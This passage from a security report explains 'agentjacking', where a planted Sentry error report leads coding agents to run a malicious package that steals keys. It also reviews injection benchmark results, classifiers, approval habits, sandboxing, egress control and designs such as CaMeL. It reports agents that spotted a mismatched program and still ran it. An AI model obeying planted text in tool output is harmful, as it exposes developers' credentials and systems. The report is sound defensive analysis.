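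The result is also weak evidence about whether training would work. A warning is just more text in the prompt for the model to weigh against the planted text, while training changes the model itself, over many examples, before any attack. A model that disregards a one-line warning might still learn to resist planted instructions.

### How makers train resistance

One method trains the model to follow a ranking of messages by role, which OpenAI calls an instruction hierarchy. Text from tools has no authority of its own in this ranking. The model trains on conversations in which a lower-ranking message contradicts a higher-ranking one, and it receives a reward for obeying the higher-ranking one.

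This works best when the planted text plainly conflicts with the request, as when a user asks for a summary of an inbox and an email contains instructions to forward the messages to a stranger. Tenet's fake report didn't conflict with the request, because the developer had asked the agent to fix the open issues and the report included a fix.

A model's makers can't simply teach it to ignore every suggestion that comes through a tool, because genuine error messages recommend commands too. The model has to learn which suggestions to follow, which is much harder.

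Makers therefore also train models on simulated attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that plants malicious instructions for the model to resist. The training is also meant to preserve the model's ability to finish legitimate tasks, since a model that learned only to refuse would be safe but of little use.

Classifiers add a check outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes "probes" that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. Claude Code's auto mode combines these probes with the classifier that reviews the agent's actions. In the online shop, a probe would check the fake report and the classifier would check the command. Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat both. But a command that looks like ordinary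 debugging has a fair chance of passing the classifier, so the defense depends heavily on the probe flagging the fake report.

### Results from September 2026

With each major release, model makers publish a system card, a long account of how they tested the model. In their September cards, Anthropic and OpenAI both used a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that holds public competitions in hijacking AI agents. Gray Swan collects attacks that worked on several models and replays them against new ones. The scenarios cover coding, other tool use, and control of a computer through its screen.

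Anthropic's version had 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5. In coding scenarios alone, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.3%. Gray Swan ran these tests without Anthropic's probes. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant, at 9.2%, and most of the rest fell between 24% and 53%.

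OpenAI reports an attack success rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra within 15 attempts, on a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks, down from 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure combines all three kinds of scenario, and Astra was tested with its safeguards on.

Astra's results were better in OpenAI's own test, where it withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for the older model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported the older model's failure rate as 3.77%, so failures fell about eighteenfold, compared with roughly threefold on Gray Swan's attacks. The two tests count success differently, which may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it. For jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden help, OpenAI kept one attacker out of the training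 to see whether the resistance carried over, but it doesn't describe doing so for this test.

Gray Swan's benchmark has a different weakness. Its attacks are fixed, and Anthropic warns that fixed attacks can give "a false sense of security". Anthropic therefore also reports results from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains. Shade practised on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then had 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against newer ones. Gray Swan has since built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one did. All four models reasoned before answering.

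| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Earlier attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

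How often attacks on Opus 5 succeed depends heavily on the attacker. A single attack from Gray Swan's fixed set succeeded 0.4% of the time, while Shade, a stronger attacker, succeeded in 91% of its attempts. The probes reduced Shade's success rate to 18%, but it still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

The figures for Fable 5.1 include requests answered by an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic puts classifiers on its Fable models to stop people using them for hacking, and when one of these blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger test. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one.

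So a safeguard against one danger made another worse, and Anthropic says it is working on the interaction. The record of zero in 2,826 is impressive, but the requests that reached Fable 5.1 weren't a random sample. The classifiers had already removed those that looked most like hacking, which may have included the most dangerous attacks.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Opus 4.8 still answers the hacking requests that Fable 5.2 blocks, but Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer of them in early testing than Fable 5.1 did. Sending fewer requests to Opus 4.8 should help against planted instructions if Fable 5.2 resists them as well as Fable 5.1 did.

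### Why a low rate still matters

Suppose a planted instruction works 1% of the time. If an attacker makes n independent attempts, each with probability p of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.01, the chance is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula tends to exaggerate the danger to a single target. Against Fable 5.1 with probes, 2.05% of the earlier Shade's attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that chance, 200 attempts would have broken about 98% of the scenarios. Shade broke only 18 of 40, or 45%, because it succeeded repeatedly in some scenarios and never in others.

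It is less misleading about an attacker who doesn't care which target is hijacked. An attacker can send the same fake error report to thousands of projects for almost nothing. In the earlier example with invented shares, 287 of the 2,388 exposed organisations had an agent that would read the fake report and could run commands. At Tenet's rate of 85%, 244 of those agents would follow it, compared with about three at 1%. That is a big improvement for the companies, but three hijacked agents may be enough for a thief who needs one working cloud key.

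Repeated attempts risk exposing the attacker because failed reports stay in Sentry's list. A hundred of them in one shop's project would be hard to overlook. Spreading them across a hundred projects is much less conspicuous, although Nutrient's engineer did notice a single report.

### The case that training cannot suffice

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully preventable. Training only makes a model less likely to obey a planted instruction, so an attacker can keep looking for one that still works.

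This is a good argument against expecting a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how low the failure rate can go, and a company could accept one failure in a billion. Whether training can get close to that rate depends on how easily attackers find the remaining cases, so experiments are needed to find out.

The experiments so far favor the attackers. In the 2025 study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, adaptive attackers got past most of the defenses tested. Those defenses were mostly academic, but results from the stronger version of Shade suggest that commercial models have the same problem.

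A test by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf planted text in an open-source library that led coding agents to run an outsider's program when asked to check the library's security. Their *Exploit Brief* covers Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and Codex running GPT-5.5. According to The Hacker News, the researchers wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. The agents were in modes where a classifier reviews commands, so the classifiers missed the attack too.

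In some runs the newer models noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but ran it anyway. Since they had already spotted the problem, a more capable model won't necessarily avoid this failure. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained hidden instructions, both said no. Nutrient's engineer got a better answer when he asked his agent about the suspicious command, but he had already picked out the command himself.

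AI Now concludes that no model update can fix the problem. Its test supports only the narrower claim that training at two companies had left the same gap by mid-2026. The Hacker News gives no success rates, and the test didn't include Opus 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. It did include Sonnet 5, which resisted Shade better than the other three Claude models when none of them had probes. Evidently, a model can resist one attacker well and still be fooled by another's text on the first release.

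Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees with AI Now about the cause. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he says it is "not a defect that can be trained away". But he rejects the suggestion that the problem undermines the use of AI for defensive security work. He blames set-ups that give one agent untrusted text, the power to run commands and access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier as a guard. A company can change such a set-up without waiting for a better model.

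### What the makers say

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that attacks are succeeding less often and that other safeguards catch some of the attacks that training doesn't stop. Neither company claims that training will solve the problem. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to an otherwise optimistic article about Opus 5 in The Decoder.

Anthropic also argues that the Shade tests are harsher than real life. Shade trains on the scenarios it will face and gets 200 attempts at each, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks discovery with every attempt. That's fair, but agentjackers have some of Shade's advantages because they can rehearse on their own Sentry accounts. They would still have to guess the target's permissions and standing instructions.

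The makers' best results are for agents that use a web browser. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. But Anthropic had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode. The result is therefore good evidence about attacks that criminals copy from one another, but weaker evidence about an attacker who studies the current product.

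### From late 2025 to late 2026

Models have become much better at resisting existing attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported in late 2025 that strong attacks from Gray Swan succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt and 33.6% with ten. For Fable 5.1 in September 2026, the figures were 0.1% and 0.7%. The attacks changed between the two tests, so the comparison is rough, but a drop that large probably reflects real progress.

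Comparisons on the same attacks also show uneven progress. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces July results in which the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The rate for OpenAI's models barely fell, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's large gain came two months later with Astra.

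Attackers improved over the same period. Between July and September, Gray Swan's benchmark gained hundreds of new attacks, and the rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8% for Opus 5 and from 20.0% to 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some testing details also changed, but the new attacks are probably the main reason for the increases. A low score on this benchmark may not last long, even if the model doesn't change.

The change was starker for coding. In February, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test without extra safeguards, according to VentureBeat. By September, the stronger Shade was succeeding in 91% of its attempts against the newer Opus 5. It's much more likely that the February attacks were too weak to expose the problem than that Anthropic's models had become so much worse in seven months.

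The opposite happened when models controlled a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports that attackers broke through against Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those percentages correspond to 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios. In September, Shade broke through against Fable 5.1 in 2 of 14. Training, or the safeguards around the model, can evidently close most of a large gap once the maker knows about it.

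Model makers have greatly reduced the weakness, which doesn't fit Tenet's view that it is a fixed property of the models. This history does support Tenet's advice not to rely on the model alone. It is harder to say how well Tenet's own attack would work today, because its August test used Sonnet 4.6 even though Sonnet 5 had been available since at least early July. Nobody appears to have published a test of the fake Sentry report against Opus 5, Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. An unchanged copy of the June report would probably succeed against them much less than 85% of the time, but an attacker could keep rewriting and testing it until it worked.

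## Which controls on the developer's side would stop the attack?

Limits on what the agent can do can stop the attack without having to recognise it, as a security product must. For example, if a laptop can't contact unknown servers, stolen keys stay on it even when nobody notices the attempt to send them out. So although the title of Tenet Security's June report ends with "Nothing Catches It", Tenet also offers free settings that should contain the attack.

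### What existing security tools would notice

The Hacker News quotes Tenet as saying that the attack bypasses endpoint detection, web application firewalls, access management, VPNs, Cloudflare and firewalls. The online shop's debugging session showed that this is true of web application firewalls and access management.

The claim is weaker for endpoint detection. This software typically records which program started which, so a company could have it flag a coding agent that launches a package nobody there has used before. Developers often try new packages, so this would raise many false alarms, and most companies probably don't do it. The claim is weaker still for ordinary firewalls, because they can also block outgoing connections to unknown addresses, which is Tenet's own main recommendation. The attack gets past firewalls that let a developer's laptop contact almost any address.

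Tenet's field test can't show how often security tools worked. Hyrax's *Agentjacking is operational* (2026) lists a cloud security vendor among the confirmed targets and concludes that no security tooling predicted safety. But if a product had blocked the package, Tenet would have heard nothing from that company, and any alarm raised after the package ran would have gone to the company's security team, not to Tenet.

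People sometimes catch the attack too. An engineer at Nutrient distrusted a package that was probably Tenet's, and his coding agent agreed. The claim that "nothing catches it" is therefore false in general, though it is a fair warning about security products in their usual settings.

### Agent-jackstop and the default settings

Tenet's free settings, called agent-jackstop, have four parts, according to Callahan. The main one blocks outgoing network connections except those on an approved list, or allowlist, which should stop the download of the malicious package and the message that carries the data out. The agent also has to ask before it runs any command, and the programs it starts can't read the folders where developers keep AWS and SSH keys. Finally, the agent has a standing instruction to treat logs and tool output as untrusted. Individuals can install the settings, or a company can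 push them to its managed laptops.

The standing instruction is an odd inclusion, since Callahan reports that Tenet also wrote "You cannot fix this with a better prompt". It takes almost no effort to include, but the real protection has to come from the other three parts. Agent-jackstop covers only Cursor and Claude Code, and Callahan notes that it limits the damage without eliminating prompt injection. Neither Callahan nor Hackread mentions a test of the fake Sentry report against an agent with these settings. Tenet already has the report and the agents, so it could easily run one.

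Codex may need such settings less. By default, its command-line version can change files only in the current working folder and has no network access while it runs commands, according to Vaughan. The cloud version also "blocks internet access during the agent phase" by default, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in *The frontier labs just made agent egress control official* (Daljeet, 2026). Under either default, Tenet's command should fail when it tries to download the package.

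Cursor relies more on user approval. By default, terminal commands, new MCP connections and individual MCP tool calls all require it, according to documentation from late June reproduced in Tech Dev Notes (2026). Cursor's own tools contact only GitHub, web search providers and links they retrieve directly, but this restriction may not apply to a program the user has allowed to run. Cursor describes the modes that skip approval prompts as "best-effort guardrails", not a hard security boundary.

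Claude Code's default has changed since Tenet's report. It originally required approval for every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Since August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Anthropic initially left auto mode optional for Enterprise and API customers but planned to make it their default too. The sandbox is a separate setting.

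In June, the defaults of all three products should have interrupted the attack. Claude Code and Cursor would have asked before running the command, and Codex would have had no network access. Tenet still got the attack to work on all three. Most likely, somebody had loosened the settings or approved the command.

### Approving by habit

Both seem common. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they are paying attention.

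Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. Once in each session, the vendor running the study replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that it missed, so the testers and the classifier together would have stopped 943.

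Anthropic was arguing for its new default, and the testers were probably less careful than they would be on their own laptops because they had nothing of their own at risk. But even if real developers were three times as careful, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

If Tenet measured its 85% success rate with approval prompts turned off, turning them on would lower the rate only to about 73%, assuming developers caught the planted command as often as the testers caught theirs. At the classifier's catch rate, it would fall to about 9%. Both estimates are probably too optimistic, because Tenet's command looked like ordinary debugging. The classifier also has to judge the command before the package runs, and the theft happens inside the package.

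Anthropic's other tests of the classifier had mixed results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but the classifier had almost nothing to catch, since only 0.09% succeeded when the models ran without it. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with a similar automatic reviewer, 5.83% of attempts succeeded.

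Approval prompts would work better if there were fewer of them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84% in its internal use, because the agent could act freely inside the sandbox and needed approval only to act outside it.

A company can also decide in advance which actions need approval. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* gives the example of an agent that may process an approved invoice by itself but must ask before paying to renew a subscription. In the online shop, the agent could edit the checkout code and run the tests freely, but ask before installing a package that the project doesn't already use. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* adds that approving a sensitive action once should never approve it for the future. That is good advice for rare actions, but applying it to every command would again give developers too many prompts.

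The request for confirmation also has to come at the right step. Vaughan recommends a Codex setting that asks the developer to confirm MCP tool calls, and says it would cover every action the agent proposes in response to an MCP server's output. But by his own description, the setting applies to the MCP calls themselves. It would ask the developer to confirm that the agent may read Sentry, which the developer wants, but not to confirm the dangerous command, which runs through the shell. Vaughan also suggests a script that looks for suspicious commands before each call to Sentry, but at that point it can check only the agent's query, not Sentry's reply, which contains the planted text.

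### Egress control

A network rule works even when the developer is tired. *Egress Control for AI Agents* recommends sending all of the agent's traffic through a proxy, a program that relays connections, and blocking everything the company hasn't explicitly allowed. The proxy has to sit where the agent can't bypass it. The paper also advises companies to record the agent's normal traffic for a while and build the allowlist from that, since people are bad at guessing what their software contacts.

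The main drawback of an allowlist is keeping it complete. Builds and tests break if the list is too short, and somebody has to update it when the project adopts a new service. Developers who lose an afternoon to a missing entry may well ask to have the rule removed.

An allowlist also doesn't stop malicious code from coming through the sites it allows. Vaughan's sample list includes the public npm registry, which many JavaScript projects would need. Tenet's package came from that registry, so it would still download and run, but it couldn't send anything to Tenet's server. A company could prevent the download by using a private registry that holds only packages it has approved, though this would take more upkeep. Blocking the network also doesn't stop a program from deleting or changing files on the laptop, so the sandbox has to prevent that.

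### Whether sandboxing failed

CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reports that sandboxed agents still read the planted instructions and successfully acted on them. If that were true of sandboxes in general, much of the advice in this area would be wrong.

The claim probably comes from a case Hyrax describes, in which Tenet reached a sandboxed Codex agent in an automated pipeline on the cloud service CircleCI. According to Hyrax, the planted text arrived in data the agent was supposed to read, "bypassing network restrictions entirely".

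A sandbox doesn't stop the agent from reading the fake report, because the report arrives through a connection that the developer deliberately opened. In Codex, that connection is also outside the sandbox.

Following the instructions required a network connection, because Tenet's command had to download a package and the package had to report what it found to Tenet's server. If both happened, either the command ran outside the sandbox or the sandbox allowed outgoing connections. Pipelines often allow such connections so that they can fetch a project's libraries. If neither happened, the agent may have tried to follow the instructions but achieved nothing. Hyrax doesn't say which happened, so the case doesn't show that a sandbox with its network turned off would have failed to stop the attack.

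Sandboxes vary a great deal. NVIDIA considers it mandatory for a sandbox to control network access and to block the agent from writing to files outside the project or to configuration files anywhere. Some configuration files contain commands that run later outside the sandbox, so a change to one could outlast the session. Dartmouth prefers a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, to a container, which shares the core of the laptop's system.

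Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. This helps explain why Anthropic put so much effort into a classifier that works without set-up. The maintenance may be tolerable for a team whose tools rarely change.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent

If the malicious package runs but finds no keys, the thief gets much less. Agent-jackstop protects the folders where keys are often stored, but Callahan's description doesn't mention environment variables. If the tool doesn't protect them, that is a serious gap, because the package that Nutrient examined sent the developer's environment variables in full.

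*Secure agent setup*, a guide from the open-source project Apache Magpie, has developers start Claude Code through a small program that first removes any environment variables that look like credentials. The setup then turns on the sandbox, which stops shell commands from reading files outside the project. The agent could still open those files with its own file-reading tool, so the setup blocks that separately. It also requires confirmation before the agent publishes anything other people can see.

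Apache says the set-up does not eliminate the risk but "reduces it to the project tree", meaning the folder with the project's files. For some companies, the code in that folder is the most valuable thing on the laptop. Developers also need another way to supply keys when a task requires one. NVIDIA recommends injecting secrets from outside, so that a tool can use a key without the agent holding it. If that fails, keys that expire quickly and open only one service would limit the damage.

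### Letting the agent read but not act

A company can also have an agent with no command-line access read Sentry and summarise the open issues, leaving the developer to decide what to do about them. This agent cannot run the planted command. At worst, the summary passes the command on as bad advice, which the developer may recognise if it recommends a package they have never heard of.

The developer loses much of the convenience, since somebody has to pass the findings by hand to the agent that writes code. Tenet's August demonstration with Seer showed that automating this step would bring the danger back, because the coding agent would trust the summary. It would be safer to pass on only a few fixed fields, such as the file, line number and error type, after checking that each contains what it should.

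Hyrax proposes a later check, in which a reviewer examines the agent's code changes before the company accepts them. This could catch malicious changes to the shop's code, but it would come too late to stop Tenet's attack, where the package takes the keys as soon as it runs and may leave the code untouched. Hyrax calls this check the last defense, possibly because it sells code review.

| Limit | Stage it breaks | What can still get through | Cost in work |
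|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of commands | The agent runs the planted command | Commands that people approve by habit | Constant interruptions, unless only rare actions need approval |
| Egress control | The package downloads; the data leaves | Traffic to allowed sites; damage to local files | Building the allowlist and keeping it current |
| Sandboxing | The program reaches files and the network | Damage inside the project folder; anything an exception allows | Configuring each new tool |
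| Credentials out of reach | The thief obtains keys | Theft of source code and other project files | Changing how tools receive their keys |
| Read-only agent for outside data | A report leads directly to a command | Bad advice that a person or another agent follows | Passing findings on by hand |

A small team that can manage only one of these should probably start with egress control. It can interrupt the attack at two points and doesn't depend on the model or the developer noticing anything. Tenet and NVIDIA both put it first, although only one of them argues that existing controls are inadequate.

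### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

These limits work better as part of a plan for which capabilities the agent may have at the same time. The simplest such plan, based on Willison's "lethal trifecta", is to remove at least one of three conditions: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, or a way to send data out. Sophos, a security company, similarly advises assuming that an attacker will compromise the model and containing the damage with controls outside it.

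The trifecta covers stolen data but not other harm. In Tenet's Cloudflare demonstration, the agent redirected a company's web and email traffic, which would be damaging even if no secret left the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from October 2025, therefore widens the last condition. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
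- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta says the agent should not work unsupervised and suggests human approval or another reliable check. Relying on human approval brings back the problem of people who approve by habit. Willison liked the rule but objected that two properties can be enough for harm, since an agent that reads a stranger's text and can change things may do damage without seeing private data.

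*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that tries to make an agent with all three properties safe. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so it can only extract values, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against fixed rules. A planted instruction can't add a step to the program, though it might corrupt a value.

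CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, though its models typically generated nearly three times as much text. A follow-up, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026), applied the idea to agents that control a computer through its screen. The protected agents lost much more performance there, keeping at most 57% of what leading models achieved.

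Debugging is probably one of the harder cases for CaMeL. A program written before anyone has read the error reports could fetch the issues, find the relevant files and run the existing tests. But a programmer usually decides what to try next after seeing what went wrong, and CaMeL restricts how the error reports can influence that decision. Sophos writes that no production-grade version of CaMeL exists and that no mainstream agent, including Claude Code and Cursor, has adopted the design.

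The online shop could apply the Rule of Two today. In the original session, the agent read strangers' reports, had access to the developer's keys, and could run commands with an open internet connection. The shop still needs the reports, because they describe the problem with the checkout page. So the developer would put a copy of the code in a virtual machine, leave the keys outside, and turn off network access for the commands the agent runs. The agent could still read from Sentry, but not write to it. It would still see private code, but it could change only the copy and couldn't send anything out.

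The developer has to install the project's libraries in advance and move the finished changes over by hand. After twenty minutes, the developer has five proposed fixes to review. The sixth issue has produced only a failed attempt to download an unfamiliar package, which gives the developer a reason to read the error report.
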